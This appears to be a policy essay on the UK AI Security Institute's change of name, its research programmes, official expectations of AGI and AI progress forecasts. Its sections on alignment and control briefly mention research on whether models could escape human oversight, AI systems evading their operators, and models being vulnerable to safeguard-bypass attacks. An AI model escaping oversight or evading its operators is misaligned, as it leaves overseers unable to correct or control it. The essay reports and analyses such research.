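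AISI has more recently begun helping to write technical standards. In October 2026 it published its first views on best practice for companies developing frontier AI, which Narayan presented as the start of a significant role in shaping international standards. On 30 November Burnham promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). AISI has also continued its older work on international scientific reports. It coordinated the first edition of the report that Kyle cited to Onwurah, and it shared the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

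### Crime, society and bias

In mid-2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was still recruiting for its criminal misuse team, as it explained in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, but it already had a simple test of whether models would help criminals. Researchers and government partners wrote a set of requests for technical help with crimes, some plainly harmful and others with possible innocent uses, and reworded them many times. They put the requests to a range of models and had another AI model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal.

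The researchers acknowledged this test's limits. It used only text and single requests, and it measured whether a model was willing to help, not whether that help would make a crime easier. They planned to compare people using AI with people who had only an internet search. In December 2025 AISI set out its approach to AI-generated child abuse images, and in early 2026 it published a broader way of measuring how far models could assist in three complex cases of fraud and cybercrime.

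The AI Security Institute (AISI) expanded its research on society despite the sentence on bias. In its May 2025 agenda, AISI called its programme on "societal resilience" a new activity for the year. The programme's subjects included people relying too heavily on AI, disruption to the labour market, the effects of mass-produced AI content, and instability when many AI agents interact. A separate programme, on "human influence", covered manipulation and emotional dependence on chatbots.

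AISI later published studies on most of these subjects. They examined whether chatbots inform or misinform voters (September 2025), how chatbots persuade people (December 2025), and how much they raise workers' productivity in common tasks (February 2026). Misinformation, which the government had paired with bias at the 2023 launch, therefore remained a research subject. A grant programme for making society more resilient to AI also continued through the name change. AISI opened it to applications in October 2024, offering up to £200,000 per project, and announced the 20 winners in April 2025.

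Bias is not one of the agenda's six areas of risk, but none of the work on AISI's list from 2024 is about bias either. Kyle therefore seems to have removed a subject from the institute's stated remit without ending any active research, though there may have been unpublished work on bias.

### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment research is about making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Control research has the more modest goal of limiting and monitoring systems so that they cannot do serious harm even if their aims are wrong.

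AISI was working on loss of control before 2025. In August 2024 it announced projects on safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. AISI wanted to concentrate on risks from autonomy and loss of control.

AISI's work on the control of AI systems grew after its change of name. On 11 March 2025, less than a month after the change was announced in Munich, it published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. Its first grant fund under the new name, described in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* (2025), offered up to £200,000 for research that included the oversight and control of highly capable systems. In the May agenda, control and alignment had separate programmes, and a team on autonomous systems studied whether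 models could escape human oversight.

The agenda also plans for AI that might surpass AGI. The control team wanted methods that would remain sufficient "as AI capabilities progress towards AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people). The alignment team's first aim was to ensure that AI systems stay honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence". AISI was planning this research a month before the publication of the defence review, which mentions AGI only twice, and briefly.

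AISI pays for outside research on these problems mainly through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the two questions the project funds work on: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. On 19 February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects. By then, new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million.

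If the full £27 million went to the first 60 projects, they would receive £450,000 each on average, more than twice the maximum grant from the Challenge Fund. The true average is probably lower, because AISI expected to reopen applications that summer. The £27 million includes contributions from partners, so not all of it is government spending on alignment.

By late 2026 the institute was also advising the prime minister directly on loss of control. On 29 November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from frontier AI (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and the next day he read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs. The directors warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits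 Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

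## What the change of name said about official expectations

Kyle changed AISI's name but insisted that its work would not change. Officials and outsiders have offered four explanations for the new name. Ministers may have been dropping their concern with social harms such as bias to favour growth, or choosing a word that Washington would like. They may have wanted a name that fitted what AISI already did. Or they may have come to see advanced AI as a near-term problem for the security services. The new name would be evidence of how fast ministers expected AI to advance only if the last explanation is right.

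### Bias and growth

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI benefit society, said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias from AISI's remit. He feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed, including some the government had promised AISI would tackle, and that scandals over biased AI could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development".

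Kyle had left bias to other government programmes, but these lack AISI's main asset, early access to the most capable models. AISI might have a new model before the public does, but checking whether it gives worse medical advice when the patient is a woman, for example, would no longer be AISI's job, and it is not obvious who else in government could do it in time.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) did more work on social harms after February 2025, which suggests that ministers were not retreating from the subject in general. It expanded its research on persuasion and emotional dependence, and in June 2026 it published RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. The retreat was from bias, which is narrower than Birtwistle feared. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* went further than he did, reporting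 that AISI would drop its focus on "the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime. That report was wrong, since AISI has a growing programme on loss of control.

Growth was a real motive, since the government put "unleash growth" in the title of its press release. But people who wanted faster adoption of AI were disappointed too. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation argued that ministers should have created an "AI Solutions Institute", a global centre for good practice in using AI, and thought they were instead doubling down on "narrow AI risk". If Kyle had been trading safety for growth, the change should have pleased her.

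### Paris and Washington

Kyle spoke in Munich three days after the end of the AI Action Summit in Paris. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told the summit he was there to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He also said that American AI must stay free of ideological bias and not become a tool of censorship. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

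The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address "harder questions", The Independent reported. In an ITN interview reported by Brooksl, Kyle said Britain agreed with the vast majority of the text and had signed the summit's other agreements, but the main one did not deal with his national security concerns.

Several observers connected the refusal with the new name. Birtwistle said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes both decisions as part of a turn away from AI safety and towards America's new priorities.

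The best evidence for this view is the phrase "freedom of speech". The government had never given AISI a role in policing speech, so promising that it would not focus on the subject changed nothing in practice, but the promise would have been welcome to an American administration worried about censorship. Kyle also assured his audience in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access", and ten days later he told the Commons that American companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously".

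Britain had a practical reason to be tactful. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on the goodwill of frontier companies. Most of those companies are American, and if they or their government came to see AISI as an obstacle, it could lose the access its testing depends on.

Diplomacy may well have influenced the name, but it is hard to see much effect on the research. If pleasing Washington had been the main purpose, AISI would probably have gone easier on American models and avoided the word "safety". It did begin testing Chinese models, which presumably suited the Americans, but it also published an investigation into the behaviour of Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI still states on its website that governments must help make AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and in June 2026 Britain and Germany issued a joint statement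 on "advanced AI safety and security".

The American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, as Opinio Juris notes. If Kyle was trying to match Washington's vocabulary, he correctly anticipated that it would drop "safety", but not that it would choose "standards and innovation" over "security". The American body kept testing models, as its joint work with AISI on Kimi K3 shows, so a government can remove "safety" from an institute's name without giving up the work.

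### A more accurate name

Kyle's own explanation was that the old name had been misleading. He told Brooksl that he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". Since taking office he had seen AISI studying the chemical, biological and radiological capabilities of new models, and he said he was now being open about this "for the first time". That was an exaggeration, because AISI had published some of its results in May 2024. But most people had probably not noticed them, and someone who knew only the name might have thought AISI dealt with offensive chatbots.

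Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at AISI, broadly agrees. He says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that the new name reflects a strategic focus on larger-scale risks, including cybersecurity.

"Safety" had also become an awkward word. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* argues that some people had stretched it to include emotional harm, which is a partisan subject in the United States. It also claims that AISI would now deal only with harms that have "a clear perpetrator", such as fraud and cyber-attacks. This fits the examples in the government's press release but not AISI's work on loss of control, because there may be no perpetrator when an AI system evades its operators.

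If this explanation is right, AISI's work should have stayed much the same after the name change, and it mostly did. Even the new criminal misuse team extended AISI's existing work on misuse.

This doesn't explain the timing. The old name was no more misleading in February 2025 than it had been when Kyle took office the previous July. In January, ministers had agreed to Clifford's recommendation to support and grow the "AI Safety Institute" and its research on "foundational safety", apparently without thinking the name needed changing. In the month that followed, Donald Trump returned to the White House, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and surprisingly capable model, and the Paris summit took place. Trump's return and the summit suggest diplomatic reasons for the change, but DeepSeek's model could have changed ministers' minds about AI itself.

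### A higher estimate

Kyle's Munich speech, which was much more alarming than the press release, is the best evidence that ministers had become more worried about advanced AI. Kyle cited DeepSeek as proof of how suddenly AI could advance. He said AISI's research showed a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. In 2024, models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. Every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attacks designed to bypass its safeguards. Kyle thought it "almost certain" that these capabilities would keep improving, and he saw "glimmers" of agents that could act on their own.

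He then went further, saying that losing control of advanced AI systems, "particularly Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". This is a much stronger statement about AGI than the one the defence reviewers made less than four months later, and it came from a serving cabinet minister rather than an outside author.

The statement is about how bad losing control of AGI would be, not how soon AGI might arrive. A minister could think AGI is decades away and still call losing control of it catastrophic. The test results don't settle the timing either. A model that answers exam questions as well as a doctoral student may be unable to run an experiment, and Kyle did not suggest a date by which models would be able to.

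Kyle also seems to have been less willing to talk about AGI in London than in Munich. The term does not appear in the press release, his written statement to the Commons or his letter to Onwurah. In the letter, he repeated the claim about an upward trend and warned of risks from the models themselves. Perhaps he thought AGI too speculative for Parliament, or mentioned it in Munich because he was speaking to a security audience. Either way, if ministers had adopted AGI as a planning assumption, they would probably have told Onwurah, the chair of the science committee.

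Ministers who had raised their estimate should also have started preparing for the consequences, and they did, but most of the preparation came well over a year later. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), given at a cyber security conference, described how Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and said AISI had tested Mythos. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that the government would consider loss of control as it strengthened the rules protecting essential services. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for.

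On the same day, Narayan spoke of Britain crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". At the end of November, Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week, The Straits Times reported.

The announcements of 2026 show that the government's expectations had risen, but they are weak evidence of what Kyle expected in February 2025, because they came under a different prime minister and after models had become far more capable. AISI's research agenda of May 2025, which planned for AI beyond AGI, is closer in time. Yet AISI had been preparing projects on loss of control since August 2024, so its scientists were taking very advanced AI seriously before the institute was renamed, and the speech may show that Kyle had come to do the same.

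### Why the name fits both diplomacy and alarm

"Security" is a natural choice both for a minister who wants to please Washington and for one who thinks dangerous AI is near. If each would choose it 80% of the time, someone who thought the two motives equally likely before hearing the name should still think so afterwards.

An action that one of these ministers would take much more often than the other would be better evidence. One example is a law forcing companies to give AISI their models, which would probably annoy both the companies and the American government. Suppose the alarmed minister would propose such a law 60% of the time and the diplomatic one 20%. If both views start out equally likely, a proposal would make alarm three times as likely as diplomacy. The lack of one would make diplomacy twice as likely as alarm, because the diplomatic minister would fail to propose the law 80%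 of the time and the alarmed one 40%. These numbers are invented, but AISI still had no such power in November 2026, which counts somewhat against the view that ministers were alarmed in early 2025.

The two motives can also reinforce each other. A minister who fears what the next American model might do has more reason to stay friendly with the people who can let AISI test it, so not every sign of diplomacy is proof that Kyle was not worried.

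### Counting the words

A hand count gives a rough idea of how far the official vocabulary changed in early 2025. The table covers the full texts of Clifford's plan, Kyle's Munich speech and his written statement to the Commons. The figures include plurals, names of organisations and, in the plan, section headings and footnotes, but not the titles of the texts. The table omits the Defence Review and the Security Strategy because there is no complete count for either. Raw totals for the Defence Review would also be misleading, because it is nearly six times as long as the plan.

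| Term | Action Plan (13 January) | Munich speech (14 February) | Commons statement (24 February) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Security | 13 | 15 | 12 |
| Risk | 9 | 16 | 8 |
| Frontier | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| General intelligence, or AGI | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Approximate length in words | 8,500 | 1,200 | 600 |

Relative to length, Kyle used "security" in Munich about eight times as often as Clifford had a month earlier. But six of Kyle's 15 uses are in the names of AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. Several of Clifford's are about economic security, such as having enough data centres in Britain.

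The word "safety" appears at almost the same rate in the two texts, but Kyle used it only in names, once for the institute he was renaming and once for the *International AI Safety Report*. He did the same in the Commons statement. Clifford also wrote about safety as a field of research and as something countries could approach differently.

The counts for "risk" are just as misleading. All 16 of Kyle's uses in Munich concern dangers from AI. Only one of Clifford's nine clearly refers to the dangers of AI in general, in a sentence about protecting citizens. The others concern things like the risk of investing too little or the need to tolerate scientific risk when backing companies. He wrote "frontier" 19 times largely because he wanted Britain to have companies at the frontier.

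Most of these differences come from the subject and the author. Clifford was an entrepreneur writing about growth, and Kyle was a minister telling a security conference about a security institute. The speech and the Commons statement are a fairer comparison, because Kyle was responsible for both and they cover the same announcement. The most interesting change between them is the loss of the single reference to AGI.

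### Securitisation

Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" to mean treating an issue as a matter of national survival, which officials can then use to justify exceptional measures. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht applies the term more broadly, to any shift of AI, or of decisions about it, from the civilian and commercial world to the national security world. He describes a scale of securitisation with the Manhattan Project at one end, energy production in the middle and the internet near the other end.

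Kyle used the language of survival when he said that losing control of AGI must be avoided "at all costs", but the government did not take exceptional measures. Testing remained voluntary, and AISI stayed in a civilian department and continued to publish much of its research. On Leicht's scale, Britain had moved only a little.

There is a good case for moving further. A civilian researcher can ask a model how to make a nerve agent, but may need a defence chemist to judge whether the answer would work. The security services also have intelligence that no company can reproduce about what hostile states and criminals are trying to do. And politicians who would never regulate AI as a commercial product may act if they see it as a threat to the nation. Leicht, who is sceptical of securitisation, suspects that some safety advocates favour it for that last reason.

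Leicht's main objection is that secrecy weakens outside scrutiny. Officials can dismiss independent experts for not knowing the classified evidence, and can keep difficult decisions away from the public. Kyle had already accepted some loss of scrutiny, telling his Munich audience that Britain would share its test results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. Leicht also argues that securitisation is hard to reverse, because information stays secret and companies come to depend on defence contracts. He adds that developers may cut more corners on safety if governments turn a commercial race into a military one.

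In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf was more concerned about the armed forces' own use of AI. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would examine military systems, whose sensitive training data an enemy might extract, but warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could give those systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept independent of industry partnerships, which is difficult for AISI while it depends on companies for access to their models.

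Securitisation can also reduce the number of people able to help. Wallich told GovInsider that Britain's lengthy and restrictive clearance process can stop experts who have not lived in the country for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. This is a serious problem for an institute trying to recruit from a small international field.

Leicht's essay, written about a month after Kyle's announcement, mainly criticised people who treated securitisation as inevitable. He thought organisations were adopting the language of security because they expected everyone else to, and were thereby helping bring about the trend they predicted. "Quick, rename the safety institute!" he joked. If he was right, the new name may have helped draw AISI closer to the security services, regardless of what Kyle expected of AI when he chose the name.

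## How soon the documents expected advanced AI, and what has happened since

Kyle gave no date for AGI when he warned about it in Munich, and neither did the Strategic Defence Review. Clifford's date of 2029 was for when AI would be important to the economy and national security, which may not happen at the same time as AGI.

| | Term used | Date given | Condition attached | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
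| Action Plan | AI as "a dominant factor" | 2029 | Progress continues at the rate of the previous five years | Targets for 2030; a ten-year investment commitment |
| Defence Review | Artificial General Intelligence | None; forecasts are "uncertain but shortening" | None | Armed forces for 2035; strategic context to 2040 |
| Security Strategy | AI and other "frontier technologies" | None | None | The current Parliament, which must end by 2029 |

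The date and condition in the last row come from McFadden's statement to the Commons on the day the government published the strategy.

The apparent disagreement between the three documents could come mostly from the different periods they had to cover, and a single forecast could lie behind them all. If everyone who wrote them had privately expected AGI in 2031, Clifford could still have written that AI would be a dominant factor by 2029. The defence reviewers would have had to mention AGI, because it fell within their period, and the Security Strategy could have left it to the next Parliament.

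The chapter of the Defence Review that mentions AGI puts dates on other uncertain developments. It says the Arctic is likely to be free of ice every summer by 2040, and that China should have 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. The reviewers could have given a range for AGI too. They probably thought the forecasts disagreed too much to be useful, which would have been a fair judgement in June 2025.

Clifford needed a date more than they did, because he was asking for money and the Treasury would want to know when it might see benefits. He also avoided an argument about what AGI means by not using the term. His other remarks on timing are more cautious than the one about 2029. He writes in the Action Plan that national champions "may be" a critical pillar of security by the end of the decade, and that AI "could be" the government's best lever for its missions if the present pace continues.

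The Security Strategy covers almost exactly the years up to 2029, the date in Clifford's forecast, and half of that forecast concerns national security. McFadden did not say at the strategy's launch that ministers had adopted 2029 as a planning assumption, though the launch was an obvious time to say so if they had.

### Testing "uncertain but shortening"

The reviewers were right on both counts. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and track their accuracy, was that a general AI system was about 50 years away. By December 2024, the median date was 2031. It was still in the early 2030s when the Defence Review came out, so the shortening on that site had at least paused by then.

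Professional researchers also brought their dates forward, though by less. The research group AI Impacts surveys them on when machines, without help, will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was about 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the next survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in late 2023. The researchers in the later survey also gave a 10% chance of it happening by 2027. A planner who took that survey seriously in 2025 would have had to allow both for AGI arriving within two years and for it still not existing in 2045.

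Forecasts published in 2026 were no closer together. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treated recent progress as a sign that AGI was about three years away. The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events.

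| When people answered | Who | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Metaculus | A general AI system | About 2070 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | About 2060 |
| Late 2023 | AI researchers | The same | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Metaculus | A general AI system | 2031 |
| Early 2026 | LessWrong post | AGI | About 2029 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
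| April–May 2026 | The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

The forecasts in the table come from different people answering different questions, so they do not show that forecasts lengthened by some twenty years in 2026. The institute's milestone requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile (better than nine in ten of their colleagues) in *every* occupation that is mainly non-physical, so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI meets that standard. If AI met it in 95 of 100 such occupations by 2033, but not in the last five, perhaps including judges and diplomats, until 2050, the answer to the institute's question would be 2050, although AI would have transformed the economy long before. The panel's dates also assume that the milestone comes this century, so they do not reflect any doubts panellists have about whether it will ever come.

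AI Impacts produced the clearest evidence that definitions matter, because it asked researchers two versions of the question in a single survey. The median answer was 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for machines being able to do every occupation. These dates are 69 years apart, although they should be fairly close because an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. An official who quotes either date without its definition could mislead ministers by decades.

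Metaculus instead uses four tests, one of which is assembling a complicated model car from the instructions. A system that could run a government department but lacked the dexterity to build the car would fail. The Defence Review's definition has no physical test and refers only to "a range of situations", a much lower standard than every occupation. A system could therefore meet the Review's definition years before it met the institute's, so 2050 is a poor guide to when the "profound implications for Defence" might begin.

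Some officials have used scenarios to deal with the uncertainty. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) calls the future course of AI "highly uncertain" and carries a notice that it is not government policy. It came out five days after Healey and his officials had written that capabilities were doubling every four months. The two statements are compatible, since a government can be sure of the recent rate without knowing how long it will last. The office developed its first set of scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025.

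### Whether progress continued

Clifford did not say how to measure progress. The best-known measure comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours, though the model may need only minutes.

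The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks and were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The doubling time had already been falling. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it was roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

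By this measure, progress went well beyond Clifford's condition. If horizons had kept doubling every 210 days from March 2025, they would have reached about seven and a half hours by November 2026, rather than 27. The LessWrong post had expected growth of about tenfold a year to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. But doubling every 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

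In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research institute Epoch AI found a similar change in several other measures. It dates the faster progress to about 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also warns that the acceleration may be weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

AISI's own figures concern abilities that matter to the security services. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Models could complete about half of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about one in ten in early 2024. By April 2026 Kendall was quoting a doubling every four months, down from eight. She and Healey spoke of "AI capabilities" doubling without saying that researchers had measured the length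 of certain technical tasks. There is no unit for capability in general. Laboratory tests are also easier than real intrusions, because they seldom include a defender trying to remove the model.

Clifford's own measure was computing power, and the evidence on it is less favourable to him. Epoch AI estimates in its database of models that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about ten times the training compute of Google's Gemini Ultra, announced 19 months earlier. That is a little over fourfold growth a year, which matches the slower of the two rates in Clifford's plan but is too slow to reach the 10,000-fold growth over five years that he and the government both expected. The estimate is rough, because companies rarely publish these numbers and two models are weak evidence of a trend.

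So training compute probably grew more slowly than Clifford predicted while capabilities grew faster. This was possible because companies found other ways to improve their models. OpenAI probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was the better model. Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses while answering, which now accounts for much of the best models' performance. An official who tracked only the size of training runs in 2025 could have concluded that progress was slowing.

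### What the task lengths leave out

Two statistical studies from late 2026 support METR's trend but raise doubts about its exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. An untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most capable people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also change the doubling time.

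Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a half-hour task is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably strengthens the case that progress sped up, because the best models had already passed the easier range of short tasks when the recent, faster doublings began.

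A more serious problem is that METR's main results come from tasks with answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described two exceptions. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did this worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can immediately check whether an answer is right, which is seldom possible when choosing a research question or advising a minister. But Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

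In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths people extrapolate from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google observed.

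A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, ordinary work would be some 18 months behind the tests, which would hardly matter to a forecast for 2029. Naam's finding that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026 matters more. It grew because task lengths in real work rose much more slowly than the extrapolation. Four months is a short time from which to judge, but if that continues, the delay will keep growing and a fast trend in tests will be a poor guide to the economy.

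Extending the lines to Clifford's date produces very different forecasts. If the 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 18 years of full-time work by the end of 2029. At the older rate of doubling every 210 days, it will reach about seven months. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. A model that could do even seven months of programming unaided would change the software industry, but most jobs are not long programming tasks.

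Progress could also speed up further. According to Newsroom America, METR published a heavily redacted study in November 2026 which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

### How forecasters did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. He found the leaders of AI companies a little too optimistic, and reading their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked well.

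Todd was more optimistic than most, but he also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He predicted 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and models reached 53% a year early. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by December 2027. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026).

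AI companies' revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that many readers considered wildly aggressive, had the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic was at about $65 billion. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario.

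Ajeya Cotra had a similar experience over a shorter period. In January 2026 she predicted a METR horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software much too conservative. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, close to her original guess, though on a harder set of tasks. METR's margin of error for the 12-hour model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she may have changed her mind too quickly.

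Todd's scoring has its own limitation, because many of his questions are about mathematics, programming and company revenue, and AI improves fastest in the first two, where answers are easy to check. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Clifford made much the same mistake as Todd. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and gave too little weight to further acceleration. In his asymmetric bet, Clifford considers futures in which progress slows or continues, but not one in which it speeds up, which is what happened. His unconditional prediction, that agents would come "very soon", was correct.

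The Strategic Defence Review gave no date for AGI, so it is fairer to judge it by the targets it did date. Its 2028 target for automating a fifth of the Ministry of Defence's paperwork was cautious when set and looked more cautious by late 2026. The ministry may still miss it, because buying and installing software takes far longer than developing a better model. As for the Security Strategy, McFadden's remark that Britain was "on the threshold" of something with enormous possibilities is too vague to test.

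### Dominance by 2029

The small economic effects so far are the best argument against Clifford's forecast. Jason Furman, an economist who advised Barack Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. Those gains came from investment in AI, and would have happened even if nobody found the models useful. He called the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large". Britain's productivity gains are unlikely to be much larger than America's, since America builds most of the technology.

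The effects are small partly because most people still use AI for only a small part of their work. According to Todd, workers used AI for 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025, more than most forecasters had expected. Even if AI halved the time those tasks took, workers would save less than 3% of their hours. Todd expects the share to reach 12% by 2027, which would save about 6% on the same assumption. Past technologies also took time to raise productivity. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned the buildings around the motors.

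Yet Britain's weak productivity growth makes it easier for AI to become its dominant source. British output per hour has grown by only about 0.5% a year since the financial crisis. At the 2026 Budget, the Treasury cited an OECD range in which AI adds between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year. AI would then account for more than 70% of productivity growth at the top of the range, which most people would call dominant, and a little under half at the bottom. Clifford could therefore be right about the economy even if AI's gains are modest, but only if they start to appear soon, and there was little sign of them by December 2026.

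His forecast about national security looks more likely to be right. A single capable group of hackers can do serious damage with a new model in the week it comes out, whereas productivity rises only when millions of people change how they work. Governments and companies had to respond within months to the flaws that Claude Mythos found in widely used software, long before anyone could detect the model's effect on GDP.

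## Which part of government answers for severe AI risks

When Claude Mythos exposed thousands of software flaws in spring 2026, British officials knew whose job it was to respond. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, handles serious cyber-attacks, and the Cabinet Office coordinates the government's response to the worst of them. In an April 2026 speech published by the UK government, Dan Jarvis, then security minister, said the NCSC had dealt with over 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, more than double the number the year before.

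It is much less clear who would deal with an AI system that its developer could not stop. Several public bodies would study the problem or give advice. But in late 2026 no AI law required the developer to tell any of them, and no minister had a power designed to shut down such a system.

### What the three documents assign

In the Action Plan, Clifford mostly treats the dangers of AI as a single subject. His recommendation 23 asks ministers to keep supporting AISI and to say soon how they will regulate frontier models. So he gives AISI more research to do and leaves the question of legal powers to ministers.

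The Strategic Defence Review is more specific about weapons. Besides the new research organisation for chemical and biological defence, it recommends a new military command for cyber operations. None of its recommendations concerns loss of control.

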